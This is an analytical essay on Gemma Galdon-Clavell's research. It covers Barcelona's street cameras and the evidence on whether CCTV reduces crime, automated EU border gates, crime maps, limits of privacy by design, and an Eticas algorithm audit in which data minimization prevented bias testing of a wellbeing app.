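# Gemma Galdon-Clavell on surveillance, data minimization and the governance of AI

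## Barcelona's street cameras and the question of whether surveillance works

Gemma Galdon-Clavell is a Spanish policy analyst who studies how governments and companies use technology to watch and assess people. She completed her doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in early 2012, according to re:publica's *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, a speaker profile from a Berlin technology conference, and later directed the security policy programme at the Open University of Catalonia. She had earlier worked at the Transnational Institute, a think tank in Amsterdam, and at the United Nations' training and research institute. CCCB's *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, a profile from a Barcelona cultural centre, also lists the Catalan Institute for Public Security, which trains the region's police. She therefore had some experience of the institutions that use street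 cameras before she studied the cameras.

She then became a founding partner of Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. A Georgetown University biography, the Latin America Leadership Program's *Gemma Galdon*, credits her with designing the framework behind those audits. She recommends that organisations collect less personal data, but she has also reported a case in which collecting less left nobody able to check for discrimination. Both positions depend on knowing what the data is for and whether it serves that purpose, a problem she had already encountered with cameras in Barcelona.

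### The legal terms

Her later work uses the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimization, requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. Minimization therefore depends on purpose limitation, because almost any data will seem necessary if the purpose is as loose as "security". Since the data must also be adequate, collecting too little can breach the rule as well as collecting too much.

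Article 25 requires organisations to build privacy protection into a system from the start, a practice known as privacy by design, which the article calls data protection by design and by default. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation begins any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places as an example. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, including data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

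Spain's Organic Law 4/1997 governed Barcelona's first street cameras, which went up long before the GDPR. Even today, police work against crime falls under a separate EU directive rather than the GDPR. Under the 1997 law, a regional commission chaired by a senior judge must examine each request before the police may run a fixed camera in a public place, and a negative report binds the authorities (Galdon-Clavell, Zuloaga Lojo and Romero, 2012, *CCTV in Spain*). The commission applies a test of proportionality, which requires that a measure can achieve its aim, that no gentler measure would do as well, and that the benefit to the public outweighs the harm to rights. Spain's Constitutional Court spelled out this test in a 1998 case about police who had filmed a peaceful picket, which Agustina and Galdon-Clavell (2011) discuss in *The impact of CCTV on fundamental rights and crime prevention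 strategies*.

The first part of that test is factual, because judging whether a camera can reduce crime on a street requires some evidence about what cameras do.

### Twenty cameras and no evaluation

In 2001 Barcelona installed two cameras on Carrer Escudellers, in the old town, at the corners with La Rambla and Plaça George Orwell. Galdon-Clavell tells the story in a short article, *The political economy of surveillance in the (wannabe) global city* (2011), and at greater length in her Catalan doctoral thesis, *Per què la videovigilància?* ("Why video surveillance?", 2012). The people behind the cameras called them a pilot and insisted they had never meant them as a general answer to crime. When she tried to find out who had first proposed them, nobody seemed to remember.

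In 2003 the city asked for three more cameras, and the commission approved two. One was at the corner of Carrer Montcada and Carrer Princesa. The other was at Via Laietana, a usual route for demonstrations, and the commission approved it on condition that the police did not use it while an officially notified march went by. It refused the third, on Plaça Reial, reasoning that people in that square openly express their cultural, sexual and religious preferences and that their rights are still protected when they do so in public. The city appealed and lost. It asked for no further street cameras until late 2008, and Galdon-Clavell thinks the refusal discouraged requests, since new applications slowed across Catalonia as well.

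The city then added sixteen cameras at once, bringing the total to twenty. The article places all sixteen on La Rambla in 2009, at a little under €10,000 each. The thesis gives more detail, listing nine for various points in the old town and seven for La Rambla, which the city requested in the summer of 2009 and installed in early 2010.

Nobody measured what the pilot achieved. An evaluator would have needed crime counts from before and after the cameras were installed, both for the streets in view and for similar streets without cameras. The city's police kept crime figures only by neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood total would hide any effect at the two ends of one street. Galdon-Clavell points out that this ruled out even a retrospective study.

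The commission had repeatedly asked for crime data for the area and an account of how the police used the footage. Year after year, the police wrote "no data" on the renewal forms when asked what the cameras had captured and what action had followed. Galdon-Clavell also found in the files an internal message in which the chief of the municipal police advised against handing over figures unless strictly necessary, because the commission might interpret them or find arguments in them. An evaluation was impossible because the records were kept at neighbourhood level, but the message suggests that the police were also reluctant to make one possible.

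The commission received some figures in 2008, after a senior officer warned colleagues that it would otherwise refuse renewals. Incidents in the "Orwell area" fell from 1,392 in 2006 to 792 in 2007, and those in the area at the La Rambla end fell from 1,126 to 362. Galdon-Clavell declines to use these figures because the police never specified the boundaries of either area. The cameras had also been in place since 2001, and one of the two had been out of order for five years, so it is hard to credit either with a fall in 2007.

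Eticas's later business of inspecting automated systems in use looks like a response to this sort of gap. This is an inference from the resemblance, and she does not make the link in the thesis.

### Why the cameras spread anyway

Galdon-Clavell looked in Barcelona for two explanations that writers on surveillance often give for cameras, companies that profit from them and politicians who believe in them, and found neither. Spain's camera industry consisted mostly of small family firms, and sometimes of a single engineer with good local connections. Sixteen cameras at under €10,000 each come to less than €160,000, which is too little to pay for a lobby.

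The political parties were no more enthusiastic, and none made the public case for cameras that New Labour made in Britain. The Socialists led the installations in Barcelona, where they governed, but threatened to sue over a similar plan in Valencia, where they were in opposition. The conservative nationalists had attacked the first cameras as a way to save on police officers, but included video surveillance in their own programme from 2006.

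Her thesis complicates this part of the argument. She examined applications from 72 Catalan municipalities and found that Socialist security councillors had led almost 64% of the first requests, although their party ran the town or its security department in only about 30% of municipalities. So the Socialists were much more inclined than other parties to install cameras, but they had no public doctrine to justify them. No town received regional or national money for its cameras.

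After ruling out the lobby and the committed party, she turns to electoral pressure. Parties were losing public trust, the far right was gaining seats in Catalan towns, and cameras let mayors show that the government was "doing something" about crime. She adds that the cameras did little to help the mayors politically. Joan Clos expanded the system in 2003 and did not stand again in 2007. She expected his successor, Jordi Hereu, who had also turned to law and order, to lose his own party's support.

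The pressure took the form of a campaign for "civility", meaning proper behaviour in public space. Galdon-Clavell's thesis dates the campaign's rise to the summer of 2003, weeks after the Socialists had lost more than 60,000 votes in the city. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* used the word for civility 93 times in 2002 and 314 times in 2003. The council passed its civility ordinance in December 2005, during a period when it was not requesting street cameras. Since 2006 the police have been able to fine people for begging, prostitution, skating, handing out leaflets, playing ball and painting graffiti, among other things. When the council requested cameras again in 2009, its request for La Rambla cited 18,057 complaints under the ordinance. Galdon-Clavell reads the campaign as first a substitute for cameras and later a reason for them, but she cautions that the matching dates do not prove a causal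 link.

The last factor is the marketing of the city. Barcelona was competing for investors, well-off tourists and mobile professionals, and safety was part of what it offered them. Her main evidence for this in the article is that the early cameras all stood in the centre, in places that tourists use heavily.

This last step seems the weakest, partly because of her own regional data. Among the Catalan municipalities with cameras, 72.2% had fewer than 25 hotel places per 1,000 inhabitants. Poorer towns were over-represented, as were towns where immigrants made up more than 12% of the population, which were 10.5% of all municipalities but made 45.9% of the requests. She warns that these are simple two-way comparisons. Town size or income could explain part of the pattern. Still, in the conclusions of *Per què la videovigilància?* she finds it hard to see a meaningful connection between cameras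 and tourist interests in Spain as a whole. The safe-city explanation may hold for La Rambla but not for many other places.

Galdon-Clavell therefore proposes to treat surveillance as "a political and social process with technological consequences". Scholars had tended to treat it as a technology with social consequences, starting from the camera and asking what it does to the people beneath it. On Via Laietana, for instance, the camera came after the city applied for it, the security councillor and the police chief wrote letters of support, and the commission ruled. That process determined where the camera stands and whether it may run during a demonstration.

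The reversal could also explain why the evaluation is missing. If cameras are there to be seen, officials don't need to count crimes. But Galdon-Clavell infers this motive, and the evaluation could be missing for other reasons. Officials may have believed that cameras work and never thought to check. The police may have disliked oversight of any kind, which is the plainer reading of the chief's message. In 2003 the city supported its request to the commission with an article about cameras in Birmingham, so somebody at city hall thought evidence from elsewhere would help.

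### Do cameras reduce crime?

Barcelona never evaluated its cameras, so its experience does not show that they fail. The nearest evaluated example in the thesis is Málaga, where Ana Isabel Cerezo and José Luis Díez-Ripollés studied 17 cameras in the city centre. They compared police statistics and a survey of 1,280 residents from before and after the installation, using a similar district without cameras as a control. In the police figures, the watched streets did 1.9% better, which Galdon-Clavell calls practically imperceptible, while offences in the streets nearby rose by 14.6%. In the survey, robberies of people rose by 5.4% in the watched zone and 12.5% in the control zone, but car thefts rose by 1.1% in the watched zone and fell by 6.2% in the control zone.

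One city's results can easily mislead, so the most useful check is a 2019 systematic review by the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues. They pooled 76 studies, 34 from the UK and 24 from the United States, each comparing places with cameras to places without. The figures below come from the summary of the review in the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a British police guide updated in 2021.

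| Setting or offence | Studies | Crime with cameras, against comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | no significant difference |
| Drug offences | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | no significant difference |
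| Disorder | 6 | no significant difference |

Cameras reduce crime on average, but the effect varies widely between schemes. Schemes in which staff watched the footage live and could respond cut crime by 15%, while schemes without live monitoring had no significant effect. Cameras combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, were associated with a 34% fall in crime. Cameras alone, or with one other measure, produced no significant change.

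The row for town and city centres matters most for Barcelona's first twenty cameras. It shows no significant difference, which does not mean that the effect is zero. Of the 33 studies, seven found a fall in crime, three found a rise and the rest found nothing clear. Piza and colleagues also made a more generous calculation, using only the largest effect from each study, and found a 17% reduction in crime in city centres. In Security World Market's trade press article *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*, Piza cautions that cameras will work in centres only where the maximum potential effect is achievable.

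Later publications have not changed the findings much. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police, lists a 2020 review by the same four researchers, again of 76 studies, in which schemes run by security personnel had the largest effect. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) is based mainly on the 2019 review. It adds cost evidence from 13 camera projects, where the ratio of benefits to costs varied and the cameras sometimes cost more than they saved.

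Galdon-Clavell's reading of the evidence holds up fairly well on its main point. She wrote that cameras do more in car parks than in city centres, do more against property crime than against violence, and fall short as a general remedy for urban insecurity. The 2019 figures are consistent with all of this. Her scepticism about the size of the effect now looks a little strong, since it was based on reductions of around 4%. She also overstated displacement, the movement of crime to nearby streets. She thought it was evident in many British cases, and Málaga seemed to confirm it, but only six of the 50 studies in the later review that looked for displacement reported any.

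The review offers mixed support for the cameras on La Rambla. Police watched them from a control room, and pickpocketing is a property crime, both of which make an effect more likely. But the city had justified the cameras largely by citing complaints about behaviour in public, which falls under disorder, and the pooled studies found no significant change in that category. That evidence is thin because it comes from only six studies. None of these figures covers help with investigations, which police forces also give as a reason for cameras.

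Barcelona has since gone well beyond twenty cameras, to 186 in August 2026, and plans 500 more at 34 locations by 2027, according to Barna News' *Barcelona Approves 19 Cameras for La Pegaso Park* (2026). The article puts the eventual total at 660, although the two figures add up to 686. The La Pegaso Park project, with 19 cameras, costs €528,674, or about €27,800 per camera. The 2009 price was under €10,000, but the newer figure may cover more. The Catalan commission still has to authorise each installation, and the city says the system uses no facial recognition. Across Catalonia, the police had 5,556 cameras in public space in May 2026, according to *Mapa de les 5.500 càmeres de seguretat que hi ha a Catalunya* (2026) from 3CatInfo, part of the regional public broadcaster.

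3CatInfo's *Barcelona instal·larà un centenar de càmeres de seguretat noves* (2026) reports that the new plan reaches every district, which weakens the tourist-centre explanation. The police now say that they choose sites by crime analysis. If their figures are detailed enough for that, they could also measure the cameras' effect, which nobody could do for Carrer Escudellers. Because the cameras are being installed in stages, the places still without them could serve as the comparison group.

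## Smart cities, automated borders and the limits of privacy by design

By 2013 Galdon-Clavell had widened her subject from cameras to the "smart city", a loose term for places that use sensors, networks and software to run urban services. *(Not so) smart cities?* (Galdon-Clavell, 2013) describes a market in which companies promise efficiency and cities compete to be the smartest. Critics had warned about surveillance, but she thought nobody had yet weighed the technology's potential, limits and risks together. In most cases, she argues, public officials are ill-equipped to judge either its value or its side effects on other people.

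She gives her reasons in *Smart cities with no future?*, an essay for Barcelona's city magazine. The council's guide to smart Barcelona included sustainable buildings, tourism certificates, streetlight sensors, hotels that lend electric bikes, e-government and waste centres. She saw little in common among them apart from the branding, which makes it hard to define success. Officials tend to underestimate long-term costs and believe the seller, partly because they are as fascinated by technology as everyone else and partly because they lack training in software and systems engineering. This makes it easy for companies to sell them "bad solutions for poorly defined problems".

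Her examples come from Barcelona. The guides still listed SIIUR, a system of intelligent streetlights, although it was derelict by then. The Media-TIC building had not reduced its environmental impact, and its energy use made it one of the most expensive buildings in the city to maintain. Dozens of small sensor projects had disappointed, some because they were badly designed and others because no significant investor wanted them. She gives no costs or measurements for any of these, and she calls the essay "clearly provocative", so the examples are better grounds for suspicion than for a general conclusion.

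Some of the technology did work, but it was mainly useful to advertisers. Bus stops and streetlights could detect a passing phone's MAC address, a number that identifies the device, and track it across the city. Sellers told officials that this would help them count passengers and let the police see how people were using public space. Galdon-Clavell wanted officials to ask whether they had a specific need for the information, and whether they could get it from another source or by a cheaper method. A bus operator, for instance, does not need to know whose phones are in a queue to measure its length.

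She worried more about organisations combining such data with records of electricity use, fines, court judgments and spending. They can then profile each person and make automatic decisions from the profile without the person's knowledge. But she also wrote that combining the data has "enormous promise" for public and private services.

In *Smart cities*, a review of the ethical debate, Ziosi, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) explain that promise better than she does. Around 55% of the world's people live in cities, which also produce most environmental damage. A city that analyses its traffic data can adjust transport, reduce pollution and avoid bottlenecks. In Rio de Janeiro, IBM built a $14 million operations centre that combines live data from thirty agencies, including data from traffic cameras, weather stations and police patrols. Staff who can see all of it at once should be able to respond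 faster during a storm. But Ziosi and colleagues mention the centre partly as a warning, because control rooms move power from elected officials to the people who process the data.

The review deals with ethics and does not measure how often cities obtain these benefits. Galdon-Clavell's own evidence is no stronger. In *Exploring the ethical, organisational and technological challenges of crime mapping* (2018), she called the evidence that technology directly improves services or quality of life "sparse", but cited an article from 1999.

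Ziosi and colleagues also name Barcelona as an example of a "human-driven" smart city, which puts education and social ties ahead of hardware. This is hard to reconcile with Galdon-Clavell's picture of a graveyard of smart junk. A change of government may explain part of the difference, since CCCB Lab's *Technological Sovereignty?* describes a new emphasis on digital rights and shared data after the change.

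### Automated borders

A sensor can count people at a bus stop without treating any of them differently, but an automated border gate has to let some people through and stop others.

Data collection begins when a traveller books a flight. The reservation system records contact and card details, passport information and meal choices in a passenger name record, which police can check against their own lists, visa databases and fingerprint records. At the airport, an e-gate compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the biometric record on the passport chip. Smart Borders, a plan the EU proposed in 2013, would replace passport stamps with a database of entries and exits linked to fingerprint records and watch lists.

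Eticas studied the plan for three years. Galdon-Clavell (2017) reported the results in *Human rights are at stake when we cross a border*, a comment first published in *Nature* as *Protect rights at automated borders*. Her team surveyed more than 1,500 passengers and held focus groups with guards at two airports. They also interviewed travellers and staff at 18 border crossings, embassies and visa offices.

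Galdon-Clavell objected that automated border gates place everyone under suspicion. At the time, the Schengen Borders Code, which governs the outer borders of Europe's passport-free area, let guards check returning citizens against security databases only on a "non-systematic basis". The gates run the same check on every traveller, which makes it systematic. Later the same month, the EU removed the legal basis for this argument by adopting Regulation 2017/458, which generally requires systematic database checks on EU citizens too. Her objection is still a reasonable view of what the law should be.

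Her other two complaints do not depend on that rule. The first is that automation was creating a two-tier border. Guards told her team that frequent travellers, who were usually affluent and comfortable with technology, had few problems with the gates, while older and occasional travellers were more wary. Some travellers could also register in advance, share more data and pay for a faster crossing, so she asked whether people can buy fundamental rights. The second complaint is about errors. Visa staff had trouble transcribing names from non-European alphabets and updating names after marriage. Some gates had let through people with someone else's passport, and a machine had mistaken a portrait on a T-shirt for the traveller's face. Travellers could argue with a guard but had no comparable way to challenge a false match.

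The survey used as evidence for the two-tier border missed many of the people she was comparing, because many elderly passengers declined the questionnaire and the airports kept her researchers out of VIP areas and priority lanes. Travellers often found the machine less aggressive than an official and thought it less likely to discriminate. In the *Nature* version, she declares that she directs a company that receives funding for research on related issues.

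Galdon-Clavell wanted ways for travellers to correct mistakes, better training for guards, clearer signs, more secure and transparent data handling, and an assessment of the effects on everyone involved before the rollout. She did not ask the EU to abandon the gates. Governments have since gone beyond checking identity. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) also covers systems that assess travellers' risk and monitor the border, and groups polygraphs and emotion detectors separately.

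### Crime maps

Crime mapping classifies places, with consequences for the people who live in them. Police use geographic information systems, software that links a database to a map, to overlay crime records on other data about the same streets. Chicago's police published the location of every recorded crime from the previous 90 days on a public website. An English index of vulnerable neighbourhoods combined two crime rates with poverty, unemployment, education and the share of residents aged 15 to 24.

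Galdon-Clavell accepts that knowing where crime concentrates helps the police. But she argues that labelling an area a "hot spot" can lower property values, raise insurance costs and make it harder for residents to get credit. People who already live with more crime then suffer financially as well, which she calls "double victimisation". She cites a survey in which 11% of respondents had not reported an incident because they feared for the value of their property. If that is common, publishing crime maps will gradually make the data behind them less complete.

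Galdon-Clavell asks police to practise data minimization and to anonymise what they collect. Removing names isn't enough, since an address or a pattern of movement can identify someone. She says that combining personal data in these ways would probably require a data protection impact assessment. She also wants a diagnosis of the problem and a set of indicators before anyone introduces the technology. Barcelona had neither when it installed its first cameras.

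In the same paper, though, she complains that most police maps use too little data. In one case she cites, analysts found that crime rose every Wednesday in a place with no obvious problems. It lay between an area with a serious drug problem and the city centre, where a service distributed methadone on Wednesdays. Health and socio-economic data explained the pattern, which crime counts alone had not.

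This need not conflict with minimization, which also requires adequate data. The decisive fact in the example seems to have been a service's timetable, which the police could learn without seeing any patient's record. Galdon-Clavell says in a footnote that she is asking for better and more anonymous sharing, not simply more of it. Still, a police force could quote her to support linking health records to crime records, and patients' privacy would then depend heavily on her safeguards.

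### What privacy by design can change

Galdon-Clavell and Frowd (2015) give the most concrete account of those safeguards in a list of questions in *Using Societal Impact Assessment (SIA) to Improve Technological Development*. They ask whether a border gate stores biometric data locally or in an off-site database, whether it deletes the data as soon as each traveller has passed, where the data goes and how the operator avoids unnecessary database searches. For crime maps, they ask who can access the connected databases and whether the system logs searches.

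Privacy by design can make a large difference to what happens to travellers' data after they cross a border. Suppose two gates run the same face check and let the same people through. One compares the traveller with the passport chip and deletes the image at once. The other sends the image to a central database, where it stays for years. A thief could steal the images in that database, the police could search them for a new purpose, or another agency could link them to visa files.

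Deleting data has much less effect on the crossing itself. A gate that deletes every image can still reject the wrong person, and an airport can still sell a faster lane beside it. Deletion can also make errors harder to study. Galdon-Clavell and Frowd ask for the gate's rate of false rejections, which an operator can't work out without a record of outcomes. The operator could keep anonymous counts, but a total would not show whether the gate fails older travellers or members of some ethnic groups more often.

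### Orrù's objection

Elisa Orrù thinks the problem is more fundamental in systems whose main purpose is surveillance. *Minimum Harm by Design* (Orrù, 2017) criticizes the "win-win" principle that Ann Cavoukian, one of the inventors of privacy by design, built into the approach. This principle holds that a well-designed system can provide both privacy and security without a trade-off. Orrù replies that surveillance exists to influence people's behaviour and opportunities, so an effective surveillance system will affect people however carefully it handles their data.

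She illustrates this with public transport. A free bus without tickets or cameras involves no surveillance. An anonymous electronic ticket that stores a few details of one journey involves very little, and privacy by design can deal with it. The difficulty begins when passengers need a personal card and the operator uses it to profile their habits. In her extreme case, travel is free but everyone must validate a personal card, so that the operator can turn away people it considers dangerous or undesirable. Even if the operator encrypted every record, the system would still exclude people, because that is its purpose.

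The harm doesn't require personal data either. Orrù points out that a transport company could use anonymous information about districts to cancel a bus line, which would affect everyone who lives along it. The same is true of Galdon-Clavell's hot spots. A bank can refuse loans in a marked neighbourhood without knowing who committed the crimes there or who the victims were.

Orrù tests her argument on a counter-terrorism system that Cavoukian proposed with Khaled El Emam. Software agents would search the web for suspicious acts, such as buying fertiliser that could be used in a bomb, and encrypt the identity of anyone they found. A statistical model would then estimate the threat, and investigators would need a court warrant to see a name. Cavoukian and El Emam say an innocent farmer has nothing to fear. Orrù answers that the search already uses people's data in ways they did not expect, that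 linking several acts may reveal who someone is, and that any such model will produce false alarms. People who know about the search may also become more careful about what they read and write.

Her alternative, "minimum harm by design", drops the win-win principle and treats surveillance as dangerous until proven safe. Designers would have to consider harms to equality and democracy as well as privacy, and reduce any harm they could not avoid.

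Galdon-Clavell had already accepted much of this. Her assessment with Frowd has four parts: desirability, acceptability, ethics and data management. Privacy by design appears only in the last. Desirability comes first and concerns whether anyone needs the system at all, with "do-nothing" as a possible answer. Ethics covers discrimination and freedom of assembly, and designers must justify the risks. Galdon-Clavell and Duboc (2016), in *Tailoring responsible data management solutions to specific data-intensive technologies*, apply the same order to anonymisation, which they say engineers can build only after examining the other three parts. In theory this answers Orrù well, and perhaps goes further than Orrù's own method, which concentrates on the design of a system and has less to say about whether to start one.

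The answer is weaker when Galdon-Clavell and Frowd apply it to border gates. Their questions under desirability cover savings in money and time, lessons from other countries for the EU's "own deployment", and the training of engineers. None is about whether Europe should keep human guards instead. This may be because they discuss the gates in connection with ABC4EU, an EU-funded project that was already building prototypes, and a consultant inside such a project would find it hard to recommend against building them. Galdon-Clavell and Frowd also set no threshold at which a system fails, so an operator could answer every question badly and still go ahead.

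Neither that paper nor the *Nature* comment describes a case in which an assessment stopped a system. By 2018 Galdon-Clavell seemed less interested in that possibility, at least for crime maps. She opened her paper on them with the sociologist David Lyon's line "Technology won't save us", but concluded that the point was how to use technology, not whether to use it.

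## A wellbeing app: when collecting less data hid possible discrimination

In 2019 Eticas audited a phone app called REM!X and advised its developer to stop collecting several kinds of data. The developer agreed. Eticas then could not test whether the app treated some groups of users worse than others, partly because the test needed data that Eticas had recommended removing.

REM!X came from Alpha Health, a team at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica that works on mental health technology. *Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020) describes the app as a prototype for trying out ways to help people manage anxiety and stress. Alpha Health had promised in its ethics strategy to publish an external audit every year, and this audit was the first. By the time it came out in June 2020, the company had discontinued the app.

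Users entered their mood, the mood they wanted and what they were doing, such as working or resting. The app then suggested small activities, such as reading a book, meeting friends or going for a walk. It ranked these mainly by popularity but included some random choices so that less popular ones also appeared. Eticas assessed this version. Later versions used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have liked.

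REM!X also collected data from the phone itself on ambient light and noise, physical activity, steps, battery, call duration, social contacts, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and screen locking and unlocking. The early version also used GPS and the gyroscope.

### What Eticas asked the developer to remove

Eticas considered location the main risk. Alpha Health replaced direct identifiers with codes, but the auditors cite 2013 research in which four location points were enough to identify a person. Alpha Health at first thought accurate location was vital to the app, but it removed GPS data. Eticas warned that apps, including this one, can also work out location from Wi-Fi networks.

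The light sensor was a less obvious case. It helps an app guess whether someone is indoors, but Eticas rated its value to REM!X as low and the risk of tracking or misuse as medium to high. The auditors said other sensors, such as the gyroscope combined with GPS, could supply the same information. That reasoning looks weaker once GPS is also removed.

The sign-up form asked users whether they were male, female or non-binary. Eticas saw little use for the answer, since none of the activities depended on sex and most suited anyone. It also worried that the app might infer users' tastes from their gender. In its example, a woman reports that she is at home and sad, and the app advises her to put on nail polish. Alpha Health dropped gender and, according to the auditors, also eliminated age and education.

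Alpha Health's app, which suggested walks and books, stopped asking about gender but still had permission to use SMS data. Eticas noticed that the consent form did not mention SMS data and recommended adding it, which the company did.

Removing gender made sense if the data's only purpose was to choose activities, but checking those choices for discrimination is a separate purpose that needs different data.

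### The test that Eticas could not run

Eticas had planned an algorithmic impact assessment, an examination of how an automated system affects people and groups. It was looking for differences linked to protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The plan had four steps:

1. Sort the people in the data into groups by their characteristics. The groups may overlap, so that one person belongs to several.
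2. Choose the protected groups to monitor.
3. Choose the measures. Some capture whether the algorithm treats people differently, and others whether its results affect groups differently even when it applies one rule to everyone.
4. Calculate the measures for each group, with confidence intervals to allow for chance, and compare them.

Eticas had two free software packages for the calculations, Aequitas from the University of Chicago and AI Fairness 360 from IBM, but the work stopped early. The auditors asked for data from the prototype stage, when the app still included gender and possibly age, and learned that none of the training datasets contained protected attributes. They say that examining the algorithm for bias became "a very challenging endeavour", and connect this to their own earlier advice to remove data.

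To see what they were missing, suppose 500 women and 500 men use an app and an auditor can tell which recommendations were useful.

| Group | Users | Received a useful recommendation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Men | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

If the app records gender, the auditor sees a gap of 12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Without gender data, the auditor sees only the last row, which would look the same if 120 women and 120 men had received useful recommendations. The app could have produced the gap without using gender. If most of its users were women, a ranking by popularity would tend to reflect what women liked.

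Finding the gap would not settle whether it is unfair. Martín Zamorano and colleagues give an example target in which the share of people with a good outcome should not differ between groups by more than 20%. In the invented case, the gap is under 20 percentage points, but the men's rate is 40% below the women's, so whether the app meets the target depends on how the difference is measured. The auditors also define algorithmic discrimination as worse treatment of a group that is already disadvantaged, which may exclude a gap that harms men. People can argue about these definitions, but they need the first two rows of the table to apply them to the app.

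### Interviews, comments and training sessions

Eticas turned to indirect evidence. It read the recommendations and the available documents, met Alpha Health's teams between June and August 2019, and analysed 206 user comments from Google's app store.

Some of REM!X's recommendations were grounds for concern. The app suggested horse riding and weekend getaways, which some users could not afford. It suggested enjoying Christmas but no other religious festival. Its nail-painting activity came with a picture of a woman's hands, but nobody could tell whether the app suggested the activity to women more often than to men.

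The company's own research did not help much. Its user tests had fewer than eight participants each, aged 16 to 24, and the company did not look for gender bias in them. One internal study compared gender and age groups, but only on how long people kept using the app, and found no relevant difference.

The auditors guessed each commenter's gender from names, profile pictures and Spanish adjective endings. They attributed 61 comments to women and about 23 to men, leaving around 122 unclassified. They suggested that most users might be women, and that popular recommendations might come to favour women's preferences and put men off. That is possible, but women may just comment more often than men. The app had previously asked users their gender directly, and it is strange that a privacy measure led the auditors to infer it from people's photographs instead.

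Some comments also complained about accuracy, which Martín Zamorano and colleagues connect to the missing location data. The comment they quote is weak evidence for that connection. A user had told REM!X that they were on public transport, and it recommended tidying their room or doing yoga. Since the user had already reported where they were, GPS coordinates would not obviously have helped. Three other comments criticised the app for collecting too much personal data.

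Eticas considered a trial in which a limited group of users would provide protected data. It decided the trial would be disproportionate, because it had found only low risks and the trial would create its own privacy risks. Between December 2019 and March 2020, it instead gave Alpha Health's staff three training sessions on preventing algorithmic bias.

The decision seems reasonable for this app because its recommendations were voluntary and a bad one did the user little harm. But the reasoning is partly circular, since Eticas judged the risk to be low using the same indirect evidence that a trial would have checked. An auditor who reasoned this way about software for hiring or lending could excuse a serious harm because nobody had measured it.

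The audit's conclusions are also more favourable than its evidence justifies. Alpha Health had committed not to base recommendations on protected attributes, and under that commitment Eticas recorded that it had found no direct evidence of unfair discrimination, though it could hardly have found any. Eticas also credited the app with a high level of accuracy without reporting a measurement.

The paper gives better advice for later projects. It says developers should collect protected attributes for the training sample and early tests, even if the finished product will not keep them. It also suggests user tests with more than 20 people and trials of the algorithm with more than 200. Even 200 people may be too few for the trials. With 100 women and 100 men, the confidence interval for the 12-point gap in the invented example would run from about zero to 24 points, so the auditor could easily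 miss the gap.

### The 2020 paper and the next app

Galdon-Clavell presented the case at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in the 2020 paper *Auditing Algorithms: On Lessons Learned and the Risks of Data Minimization*. Her co-authors were Mariano Martín Zamorano of Eticas, Carlos Castillo of Pompeu Fabra University, and Oliver Smith and Aleksandar Matic, both of the audited company. Smith, the company's head of ethics, wrote the foreword to the audit.

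*Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* (Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2022), which Castillo, Smith and Matic co-wrote, reports that the 2020 audit showed how "an overemphasis on data minimization" can hinder efforts to avoid bias. If a company does not collect gender, age or ethnicity, its auditors have to rely on indirect evidence. REM!X supports this criticism of taking minimization too far. Some caution is warranted because Alpha Health helped write the paper, and the account is fairly kind to the company, presenting its failing as too much care for privacy.

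Buda and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper for a stronger claim, that removing protected attributes does not reduce the risk of discrimination and can make things worse because discrimination becomes harder to detect. According to the published audit, however, leaving those attributes out had reduced the potential for discriminatory results, while making any remaining differences harder to see. Nobody measured REM!X's results by group before or after the attributes were removed, so the case doesn't show which view is right.

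Alpha Health left Telefónica in October 2020 and became Koa Health. Eticas' *Koa Health Apps Ethics Audit* covers Foundations, the commercial successor to REM!X. The app still does not collect gender or age from its everyday users. But Buda and colleagues ran a pilot bias analysis with 610 users, comparing results by age, gender, country, income, type of work and employment status. They examined the app's activities, a model for detecting declines in a user's wellbeing, and a recommender based on popularity.

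This comes close to resolving the conflict. The company keeps sensitive details out of the product and collects them in a separate study, from people who know why it wants them. But people who agree to report their income to a researcher may differ from those who just download an app. The study also covers only the March 2021 version of the software, so the company would have to repeat it as the recommender changed.

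### What later experiments add

REM!X is one case where the data was missing altogether. Perhaps more often, a company has the data but gives an outside auditor only part of it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* describes research on this situation, where "data minimisation" means sharing only what the auditor needs to look for disparities.

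The researchers simulated audits of two systems, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. They gave the simulated auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to compare the model's results between groups, one of the simplest tasks in the field, but minimizing and anonymizing the individual records could still greatly increase the error in its estimates. So an auditor may have some data on protected groups and still reach the wrong answer. That is arguably worse than Eticas's position, because Eticas at least knew it could not reach an answer.

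Other evidence is more favorable to minimization. In *Less Data, More Questions*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues tested common ways of reducing the data in recommender systems, using several datasets and models. They measured accuracy, fairness to users and fairness to providers, the people whose items the system recommends. Several of the methods improved fairness between groups of users. Collecting less data can therefore make a recommender fairer, but a company still has to know who belongs to which group to check whether fairness has improved.

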